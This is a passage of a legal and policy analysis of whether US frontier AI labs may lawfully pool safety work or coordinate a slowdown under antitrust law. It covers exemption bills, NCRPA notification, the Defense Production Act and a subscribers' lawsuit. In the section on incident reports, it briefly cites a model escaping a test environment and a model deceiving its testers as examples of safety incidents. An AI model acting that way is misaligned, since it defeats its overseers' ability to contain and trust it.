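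Before a coordinated pause, the labs must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or limit on how long the restriction can last.

| | House amendment, June | Senate bill, July | DPA voluntary agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it protects in a slowdown** | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Agreeing on a delay and coordinating it | Conduct within an approved agreement or plan |
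| **What labs need first** | Notice to the Attorney General and the FTC | Notice to the head of the Antitrust Division | Approval by the sponsor agency and the Attorney General |
| **Duration** | No limit stated | No limit stated | Five years, renewable |
| **What the public learns** | The notice is secret | The notice is secret | Officials announce meetings but can close them on specified grounds |

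The bill's "exemption" is really a defence to antitrust claims, because labs would have to plead and prove that they qualified for it. They would need to show that they acted in good faith and with the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, which means that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served other ends.

That could be hard to prove. Suppose three labs find that their newest models could help someone make a biological weapon, and they agree to delay release for three months. If a customer sued, its lawyers would look through the labs' emails. If they found a message from one executive welcoming the delay because the company's launch was behind schedule, it might put the whole defence in doubt.

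The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a pause that met these conditions, by showing that the pause was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. Because the listed risks include threatening uses of AI by countries such as China, an administration could argue that a pause would let Chinese labs catch up. Latta's version gave officials more power, because labs lost their protection if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

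The U.S. Senate bill's ban on price fixing, dividing markets and boycotts, which its supporters emphasized, limits only the protection for sharing information and assistance. The separate protection for agreements to delay AI contains no such ban. A price-fixing deal would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but a boycott might pass. Labs might agree to stop supplying a company whose safeguards they considered weak, and then argue that they were limiting the use of AI to reduce a listed risk.

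Google was the only frontier lab on the sponsors' list of organizations endorsing the bill. In its statement, Google praised the rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards and benchmarks, and did not mention delays.

### In and out of the defense bill

Senators also tried to pass an exemption through the annual defense policy bill, which often includes unrelated measures because Congress treats it as essential. The Congressional Record for July 13, 2026 lists an amendment from Schiff and Banks to the fiscal year 2027 bill. The amendment was probably a version of the exemption they introduced as a separate bill ten days later.

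*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, but it was later dropped. The bill already included other contentious AI measures. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in mid-July that Senate leaders planned to add three proposals to restrict China's access to AI chips and chip-making equipment, and that the fate of the whole bill was uncertain.

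By the time Gold reported this on September 17, Amodei's essay had made an exemption much more controversial. Two Republican senators had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*). Other Republicans supported it, including Banks, who had sponsored the bill in the Senate, and five House Republicans who had joined Latta in backing it.

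Other senators wanted Congress itself to make rules for AI companies. On the same day, Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### Would an exemption protect the leading labs?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". He warned that a few powerful labs in one country would decide both the safety standards and how fast AI development could go, and that power would grow more concentrated.

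Gomez competes with those labs, so he has a commercial reason to object, but the drafts in Congress did little to address his objection. Any two companies could have used the exemption without having to invite anyone else. A DPA voluntary agreement is better in this respect because its participants must be reasonably representative of the industry, and outsiders can attend the open drafting meetings.

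Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, was preparing to go public and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. Karpf acknowledged that this does not show Amodei was insincere, but a company in the lead has less to lose if everyone slows down.

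Anthropic answers that its preferred form of pacing would restrain only the most advanced models and leave companies behind the frontier free to catch up. That would help smaller rivals while they remained behind, but it would also remove their chance of overtaking the leaders, who would have agreed on the limit. Safety standards could harm small companies more than a pause would if customers or regulators came to expect every company to pass tests that only the largest labs could afford.

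In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington provided real leadership. The labs' record partly supports them, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for weeks without an exemption.

Supporters replied that legal uncertainty still prevented useful cooperation. Just Security cited the lack of a coordinated response to distillation as an example. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that once companies could coordinate without legal risk, they would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats. Some labs share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it has only a few members, and SpaceXAI is not one of them. Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for advice on a specific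 project, but the answer often takes months.

Distillation is a better argument for faster antitrust advice than for a broad exemption. If the agencies promised to answer AI labs within seven days, as they did for COVID-19 projects, that would help with much of the labs' pooled safety work. It would help much less with a coordinated pause, because the agencies could not change what section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids and might well advise the labs against pausing together.

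Anthropic had earlier asked for this kind of guidance. It argued that regulators should reduce legal uncertainty by explaining what safety coordination current antitrust law permits.

### Asking for rules instead

At the end of November Amodei outlined a law that would require labs to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also cap the speed at which AI could improve itself and slow progress at the frontier as a whole. Anthropic also took steps on its own, including delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei now described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but still said companies needed to slow down.

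If Congress set the speed limits, the labs would not need an antitrust waiver to obey them, because each would be following the law, as airlines at O'Hare did when they followed the FAA's order. The labs might still need protection for discussions about how the limits should work, unless they held those discussions with officials or as part of an effort to influence legislation.

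## Could AI companies lawfully pool their safety work?

AI companies could probably pool most of their safety work under existing law, without waiting for Congress to pass an exemption or set speed limits on AI development. The main legal danger is that they would learn one another's commercial plans. They can reduce that danger by controlling what they share, and several procedures would reduce what they could lose in a lawsuit.

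### What labs have done already

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, so the exercise could not have stopped the release of a dangerous one. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, speculates that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. A simpler explanation is that an unreleased model is one of a lab's most valuable secrets. AT&T likewise kept its process data from its partners in SEMATECH, even though a federal statute protected their joint research.

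Six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) also share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. The forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 but published few details of how it works. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, later testified that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, the copying of a model through mass queries. Members had not discussed how to counter it at all, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

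Some labs may have gone further outside the forum. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to counter Chinese copying of their models. Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, declined to discuss the report but said collaboration in AI was "certainly something that we monitor". He also said he was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

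### Four labs and three activities

Suppose four frontier labs agree to let one another test their new models before release. They also agree to tell one another about safety incidents, such as a model escaping from a test environment, and to share alignment methods, which are techniques for making a model do what its developers intend.

| Activity | Risk if the labs share only technical information | Where trouble starts |
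|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Low | A report reveals customers' plans, or the labs jointly decide to stop serving someone |
| Sharing alignment methods | Low | The labs divide up research topics, or promise that none will adopt a method before the others |
| Testing unreleased models | Moderate | Testers learn launch dates, likely prices or a product's strengths, or the labs agree to wait for one another's results |

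Incident reports carry little risk because they mostly describe technical failures that have already happened. They become more sensitive when the incident involves a customer. To trace a distillation campaign, for example, labs might compare suspicious accounts, network addresses and query patterns. Each lab could then decide for itself whether to block an account, but if all four agreed to refuse service to the company behind the campaign, that company could accuse them of a boycott.

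Rival companies can usually share research results, including alignment methods, as long as each remains free to do its own work. Sharing would be much riskier legally if one lab agreed to study deception by AI models, another agreed to study resistance to misuse, and each promised to stay out of the other's field, because they would no longer be competing to find the best technique. If the labs also promised not to introduce a new technique before the others, they could face the same accusation that car makers faced over pollution controls.

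Testing unreleased models is harder because a tester can learn a lot that the developer didn't mean to disclose. If a lab always submits a model three weeks before launch, its rivals can work out the launch date. The model's answers show how well it writes code, and its speed gives some idea of its running costs and therefore its likely price. A lab that learns a rival's next model is weak might postpone its own upgrade or keep its prices up.

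Felstead mentions this problem of inference only in a footnote, but it may be the hardest part of the arrangement to manage. Even after lawyers remove launch dates and price lists from the documents, anyone who uses the model can still see its abilities.

The labs could choose testers who have no role in pricing or product planning, and allow them to share only the safety results. They could submit models at a fixed stage of training, which would reveal less about the launch. Or they could send the models to an outside evaluator, who would tell the other labs only about dangers relevant to their own models. That would be the safest option legally, but the labs would lose some of the benefit of having one another's experts look for flaws.

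They would also need to leave each release decision to the lab that built the model. If no lab could release a model until the other three had approved its test results, the scheme would restrict output as well as pool safety work.

### Relying on the rule of reason

The labs could start pooling their safety work without anyone's permission and defend the arrangement if someone sued, but they would have no special protection.

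A large business customer might sue the four labs, claiming that their testers passed on launch plans and that the labs used the information to keep prices high. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court described three steps for such cases. The customer must first show that the arrangement substantially harmed competition. If it does, the labs must show a benefit to competition. If they do, the customer can still win by proving that the labs could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

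If the testers had kept launch plans to themselves, the customer would probably fail at the first step, and the labs would not need to justify anything. If the testers had shared those plans, a court could easily believe that four of the leading labs had the power to raise prices. The labs could not then answer that safety matters more than competition, because *Professional Engineers* rules that out. They could argue that testers from other companies improve the products by finding flaws that a lab's own staff miss, and that sharing tests avoids duplicate work. The customer would reply that an outside evaluator could have run the tests without showing rivals anything, so the labs should have a good answer to that before they begin.

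Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most pooled safety work. The four labs would still face treble damages if he were wrong about theirs.

### Notifying the agencies

If the labs filed a notification under the NCRPA, the customer could recover only its proven loss. The protection would take effect within about 30 days of filing. Felstead thinks jointly designing tests and exchanging technical benchmarks would probably qualify.

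The act defines a joint venture broadly enough to include informal cooperation, but guarantees the rule of reason only to someone "making or performing a contract" to carry out the venture. A researcher who phones a colleague at another lab about a strange result may not be performing any contract. Just Security argues that formal contracts often do not suit such fast-moving research, and that notification will therefore generally be unavailable.

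That objection applies more to chance conversations than to a standing programme. The four labs could sign one contract that set out how they would test models, report incidents and share methods, and later phone calls would be part of carrying it out. The contract would have to describe the work broadly enough to cover unforeseen problems. A fifth lab would have to become a party to the contract before joining a call, and the venture would have to report the change.

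Notification would not protect companies that exchanged sensitive commercial information the research did not require. Testers reasonably require access to a model, for instance, but seldom need to know what it will cost. Notification also would not stop the Justice Department from asking a court to end the programme.

### Asking the Justice Department first

In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge conduct that a firm proposes. The airlines at O'Hare benefited from a similar letter in 2004. The FTC issues advisory opinions through a comparable procedure.

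The four labs would describe the programme in detail, including who would see each model and what those people could tell their employers. This suits a fixed testing protocol better than the exchange of alignment methods, because researchers cannot describe in advance what they have not yet discovered. Both procedures often take months, so they are also poorly suited to getting advice during an emergency.

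A favorable letter would greatly reduce the risk of a federal case, but the customer or a state attorney general could still sue, and the department could change its mind. Felstead suggests that officials could make the procedure more useful by inviting labs to apply.

### Standards bodies and the Defense Production Act

The labs could instead ask a standards body to write a common test for dangerous abilities. Each lab would run the test on its own models, so none would have to show an unreleased model to a rival. However, an open, consensus-based process can be slow, and the labs could not discuss an unfixed security flaw at meetings anyone could attend. The NCRPA's limit on damages would protect the standards body, but not the labs that helped write the test.

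Felstead suggests that an auditor working for all the labs might qualify as a standards body. That would bring real testing under the act, but the auditor would have to meet the statutory requirements for openness, balance and appeals, which fit awkwardly with confidential work.

A DPA voluntary agreement would give the labs the strongest protection. If they tested models exactly as an approved plan specified, they would have a complete defence to the customer's antitrust claim under federal and state law. But the government would have to invite them, and the nuclear fuel companies waited nearly seven months for their first approved agreement. Officials would also have to attend the meetings where the labs made decisions.

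| Route | Main protection for the four labs | Likely wait | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of reason alone | A good chance of winning | None | Treble damages in suits by states or private plaintiffs |
| NCRPA notification | Guaranteed rule of reason and single damages | About a month | Exchanges outside the contract or the notified scope |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current view | Often months | State and private suits |
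| Standards body | Single damages for the body | As long as consensus takes | The labs themselves |
| DPA agreement | A defence to federal and state antitrust claims | Seven months or more | Conduct outside the plan, and probably consumer protection claims |

The labs could combine some of these. For example, they could start with incident reports under an NCRPA notification while waiting for a letter about testing unreleased models.

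### The guidelines of 2000

Until recently, companies could also consult general guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, published in 2000, explained how the agencies analysed joint projects. If rivals combined their work in a way that made them more efficient, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to any restriction reasonably necessary to achieve those benefits, even one that might otherwise be illegal per se.

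The guidelines also created "safety zones", in which the agencies presumed a collaboration was lawful. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

Neither zone would have helped the four labs much. Four labs of equal size would fit within the first zone only if each had 5 percent of the market or less. If there were six frontier labs, only two would remain outside the project, one fewer than the second zone required. The labs might have argued that universities and independent institutes also do alignment research and should count toward that requirement. That argument would not work for testing unreleased models, which outsiders cannot do unless a lab gives them access.

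The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. They advised companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead, according to American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. He later said, as FTC chairman, that the agencies had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment" and left millions of businesses without guidance.

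The withdrawal left the Sherman Act's prohibitions unchanged, but it took away a document that a lab's lawyers could use to reassure executives.

### The inquiry into replacing them

On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what new guidance should cover. They gave algorithmic pricing, data sharing and joint licensing as examples, but did not mention AI safety. Assefi said new guidelines were "key to promoting certainty".

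Several organizations used the inquiry to raise AI safety themselves. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wrote to ask for guidance on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wanted more certainty about standards and safety testing, among other things. RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks also asked for guidance on AI safety.

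The agencies first planned to close the comment period in April but extended it to May 21. They were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have published a replacement by early December. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Labs that want to know whether enforcers would object to a collaboration may therefore have to bring them a specific proposal.

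Meanwhile, *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arnold & Porter, noted in April that both agencies had signalled a continued focus on enforcement involving exchanges of sensitive information between competitors. The four labs should take this as a warning about careless testing of unreleased models more than about incident reports.

### The cybersecurity exemption

Companies once had similar worries about warning one another of cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that some firms hesitated to share such warnings with competitors because of antitrust advice, but said that antitrust law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

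Under that act, private companies do not violate the antitrust laws when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure for cybersecurity purposes. They may also help one another prevent, investigate or limit an attack. They do not need to give notice or get approval first.

The exemption might already cover some of the four labs' incident reports. If hackers tried to steal a model, the victim could probably describe the attack to the other three under the 2015 act. The labs might also be able to share the technical details of a break-in by an AI model, such as the one at Hugging Face. A report that a model had deceived its testers would be much harder to fit under the exemption, because no one had attacked a computer system.

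Lawyers who favor new legislation disagree about what the act covers. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it covers relevant safety research, but would prefer Congress to say so. Just Security concludes that the act does not cover the current set of AI risks. In the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, the sponsors of the July 2026 Senate bill also argued that AI developers had no equivalent protection.

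The act may not last long. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* reports. The latest runs until December 11, 2026, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to renew the act through 2035 in the annual defense bill. An exemption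 with an expiry date can evidently be unreliable even when it is popular.

### From a draft to a bill

The Law Reform Institute, an advocacy group, modeled its draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act on the 2015 act. The May 2025 version would have let companies exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or limit that risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still have asked a court to stop anticompetitive conduct, even if the exemption covered it.

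That draft suited pooled safety work well. Its central provision did not separately protect agreements to delay a model. Representative Latta's June 2026 amendment kept the draft's title but added protection for coordinating delays, and the Senate's July bill widened that protection. The institute's staff advised the sponsors. Its supporters' original case for sharing information thus became part of a more contentious proposal.

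The July bill's exclusive-purpose test also made it stricter about sharing. Sharing incident reports and tests for weapons-related abilities should usually satisfy it. Sharing alignment methods is less certain to qualify, because a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it follow customers' instructions better, and so sell better. If a lab adopted a rival's method partly for that reason, a plaintiff could argue that the exchange had a substantial commercial purpose.

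Congress could reduce this problem by protecting safety research that also improves products, while keeping the ban on exchanging prices. The House version of the bill had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, but AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on it since it was introduced on July 23.

### Does uncertainty stop lawful cooperation?

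Like the people who think existing law is adequate, Felstead does not argue that courts would condemn the four labs' programme. He argues that a company may still give up a lawful project because its lawyers cannot promise that it is lawful, and because an investigation would be expensive even if the company won. A lab already racing its rivals has little reason to take that risk for work that brings in no revenue.

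Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for collective safety work than the waiver debate implies, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

Many antitrust specialists seem to agree with him about new legislation. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of experts whether companies that slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, and some suggested business review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of justifying anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Agreements to slow or coordinate releases are much riskier than pooled safety work, so experts who saw no need to exempt them would have even less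 reason to want an exemption for sharing test results.

There is some evidence that legal uncertainty deters labs from cooperating, but it is limited. Meserole's testimony is the most direct, since he described conversations that his members had avoided. The Just Security article says that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers off the record. The article was written by people who helped design the proposed exemption, and it acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also prevent cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, however, have already cooperated on safety without any new legal protection. The same doubts arose in 1984, when officials told Congress that antitrust fears were blocking joint research but could not name a blocked project.

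Miller is probably right about what the law permits, and Felstead about how cautious companies behave. Better guidance would address both points with few drawbacks. Guidance would not protect the labs from private suits, which is the best argument for a statute. That statute would need only a narrow exemption for sharing safety information.

Guidance would also help test Felstead's explanation for the 2025 exercise. The Justice Department could approve a procedure for labs to test one another's unreleased models. If the labs still refused to hand those models over, fear of antitrust law was probably not the main obstacle.

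## Could AI companies lawfully agree to slow down?

A private agreement among frontier labs to slow down would probably break US antitrust law, even if the labs had good reasons for it. Any lab may slow down on its own, and Congress could order all of them to. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act could in principle protect a coordinated pause from antitrust liability, but only if the president wanted the pause.

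### Four versions of a pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that Felstead considers the most developed plan for a coordinated pause. Labs test their frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it, and other labs learn of the failure and stop developing similar models. Researchers then study and reduce the danger. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds the labs set in advance.

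Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which carry very different antitrust risks.

| Version | What makes a lab pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own judgement, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have no agreement |
| By agreement | Its promise to the other labs | Very high, because a court could apply the per se rule |
| Shared auditor | Its contract with an auditor that tests every lab's models | High, though easier to defend than a direct agreement |
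| Legal requirement | A statute | Very low, because the labs are obeying the law |

The voluntary version is the safest one available today, but it may not produce a pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that no lab could be confident the others would follow. Amodei's explanation is that the models of 2023 were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from extra time.

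The auditor version is legally riskier than it looks. Suppose one lab's model fails a test and the auditor tells a second lab to stop developing a similar model. The second lab's customers would then wait longer for a product because of a competitor's test result. Felstead thinks this arrangement still works like a coordinated restraint, even though each lab has signed only with the auditor. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among e-book publishers, although each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

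The labs could reduce this risk by letting the auditor stop only the lab whose model had failed. But a competitor with a similar, untested model could then carry on, which is the problem Alaga and Schuett wanted to solve.

### Credible promises are good evidence

Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Felstead points out that these features would help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were.

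Proving an agreement is often the hardest part of a section 1 case. Rivals frequently do the same thing at the same time for their own reasons, so the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Plaintiffs look for signs that the firms were relying on one another, and a well-designed pause would produce many of these signs.

| Feature | Why labs would want it | How a plaintiff could use it |
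|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | Each lab gives up revenue only if it can rely on the rest | As direct proof of the agreement |
| Notice of failed tests | Every lab knows when to stop | As the signal that told rivals to hold back |
| Verification | Labs can detect cheating | As a sign of a promise, since labs would otherwise have nothing to check |
| Penalties | Cheating costs more than it gains | As the kind of punishment that holds a cartel together |

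A vaguer understanding without penalties would leave less evidence, but it would also give each lab less reason to trust the others, and it might still be illegal. In *Socony-Vacuum*, a jury convicted the oil companies even though they had signed no contract and set no penalty for refusing to buy.

Verification carries less legal risk when the results do not go to competitors. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each lab, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He considers them the key step in making any commitment on pace verifiable. An evaluator who reports publicly on whether a lab has followed its own policy is not helping to enforce a deal among the labs. But if evaluators at five labs shared their findings so that each lab knew it was safe to keep waiting, a court could see the evaluators as part of such a deal.

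### Anthropic delays a model alone

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from a very large amount of data.) He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No safety or security incident prompted the delay.

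*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on advancing its models. Customers kept access to the existing models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

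This delay raises little antitrust risk because Anthropic decided on it alone, and Amodei describes the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral". Anthropic may hope that its rivals will follow, but if OpenAI read the announcement and postponed its own next training run to reassure customers, the two companies still would not have an agreement. They probably would have one if an OpenAI executive first phoned Amodei to promise that OpenAI would also wait until January, and Amodei welcomed the promise.

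Amodei thinks safer practices can spread without such a call. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is ordinary competition for staff, which antitrust law encourages. Such competition seems better suited to spreading practices like publishing risk reports than to bringing about a long pause, since a company that stops improving its products may lose customers and recruits to companies that don't.

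An offer to pause if others do is legally riskier than an unconditional delay. Under the FTC Act, the FTC can challenge an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled such a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. The company's chief executive had described, on a call with investors, the terms on which Valassis would end a price war with its only major rival. Anthropic's conditional statement in June was less specific and came with a call for talks with policymakers, so the FTC would have a weaker case against it. But a more detailed offer would worry lawyers at any lab.

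Acting alone also has limited effect. After Anthropic made earlier, temporary changes to its pace, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic has acknowledged that if one lab paused alone, another would take the lead.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paid subscribers to those services across the country. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely in public.

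The plaintiffs trace the agreement mainly to September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him that day. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by employees of leading labs, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as a sign that coordination began earlier.

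The theory of harm is that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month, and competition would have produced a much better model in March. If the labs agree to hold it back until September, the customer pays $120 for six months of the older model. An output restriction could plausibly harm consumers in this way, because courts treat lower quality at the same price as a real loss.

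The plaintiffs will probably find it harder to prove the agreement. The public responses may be only opinions that the industry should slow down, not promises to do so. The July statement is even weaker evidence, because individual employees signed it and they were asking the government for help, which rivals can generally do together legally.

OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks gives the plaintiffs better evidence. If the case gets far enough for them to demand internal documents, they could find out whether those talks covered only safety methods or also the pace of development. They might also present Anthropic's six-week training delay as proof that the labs were carrying out a deal, but a delay by one lab is equally consistent with Anthropic's own explanation.

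The plaintiffs would also have difficulty proving damages. They sued six days after the essay appeared, before they could easily point to a model that the alleged agreement had delayed. To calculate a loss, they would need to show which models the labs would otherwise have released, when, and how much more those models would have been worth to subscribers. They could ask for a court order without calculating a loss, but they would still need to show that the agreement threatened to harm them.

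The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals replace individual responsibility with collective restraint. They do not object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to labs asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also says AI could kill everyone if powerful companies control safety through "private self-serving agreements".

Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* identifies the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. No ruling in the case appears to be public as of early December 2026. If the companies ask for dismissal, the judge will assume the factual allegations are true and decide whether they plausibly suggest an agreement.

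In another case, a California federal judge dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users against Microsoft at this early stage, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The users alleged that Microsoft had forced OpenAI to use only its cloud computing. That claim concerned a supplier and its customer, so its dismissal is a poor guide to a case about an alleged pact among rivals.

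### A six-month cap on training runs

A specific agreement would give plaintiffs a much stronger case. Suppose five frontier labs agree that for six months none will start a training run larger than any the five have already completed. An auditor checks their computing records, and a lab that breaks the cap must pay $1 billion into a safety research fund.

A court would probably see that a cap on training runs was meant to delay better models, because larger runs are one of the main ways to build them. The labs might argue that they had limited an input rather than their output, since they could still sell as much access to existing models as customers wanted, train smaller models and look for more efficient methods. But cotton mills also limited an input when they capped machine hours under the New Deal, and they produced less cloth as a result.

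A more promising argument is that the cap serves a larger, legitimate project. The labs could say that they are jointly developing a test for dangerous abilities and need the cap until the test is ready. A court would then ask whether the research requires the cap. It probably does not, because researchers can build a test while other teams train models. The labs' real argument would be that training larger models before the test exists is dangerous, and *Professional Engineers* does not allow that defence.

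Felstead sees some merit in the idea that frontier AI is different in kind because its worst risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test. The engineers could have made part of this argument too, since most people who cross a bridge did not hire its designer. To accept it for AI, a judge would have to hold that the size of the danger creates an exception, even though the Supreme Court refused to look for one.

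The NCRPA would not cover the cap itself. Each lab's training runs are research outside any venture, and under the third exclusion members may restrict such research only to protect secrets or results. If a court regarded training as production, the sixth exclusion would apply instead, and it has no exception.

The labs might try to get around this by moving all their largest training runs into one joint venture and capping the size of its runs. The NCRPA could cover their joint research, but it would not cover a promise to train no large models elsewhere, and the cap would not work without that promise.

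The labs could still notify the Justice Department and the FTC of one part of the scheme, joint research on measuring training runs, and limit their liability for it to single damages. They would owe treble damages if they then used the measurements to enforce an unlawful cap.

### Would the Defense Production Act cover the cap?

Section 708 is more useful to the labs because it does not exclude output restrictions. To use it, they would need the government to find that a threat exists, sponsor the agreement and conclude that nothing less restrictive would work.

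The president must find that conditions exist that may directly threaten national defense. Supporters of an agreement could point to the July breach at Hugging Face and to Amodei's warning that a similar group of AI agents could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Opponents would answer that the breach did little economic damage and that Amodei's warning is a forecast. The statute favors the supporters because it requires only that conditions "may" pose a threat, and courts seldom overrule a president's judgement about defense. The greater obstacle is political, because President Trump has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

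Under the U.S. Code, an agreement must also "help provide for the national defense". The best argument that the cap would do so is that national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A six-month delay could give labs time to protect their models from foreign thieves and to find out whether new models might attack computer networks on their own.

The best argument against it is that powerful AI is itself a defense asset. Amodei has written that US labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If US progress stopped for six months while China continued at the same pace, the United States would lose at least half of that lead. The cap would reduce the lead by less, because labs could still improve their models in other ways, but the government might consider even a small loss unacceptable. Opponents could also point out that section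 708's official heading still includes "expansion of production capacity and supply", but the section's text no longer requires this, and courts give headings little weight when the text is clear.

Only a Senate-confirmed official could sponsor the agreement, so the "AI czar" that Trump said in September he would appoint could do so only if confirmed by the Senate. The Defense Department has the clearest link to national defense, but it wants the most capable models for its own use. The Homeland Security Department would be a better choice because its work includes protecting critical infrastructure and it could use FEMA's existing rules.

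The sponsor could also set up an advisory committee to recommend the size of the cap. Section 708 requires such a committee to include representatives of the public and a federal employee to chair it. This would partly answer critics who do not want a few large companies to set the pace of AI, though the labs would still draft the agreement.

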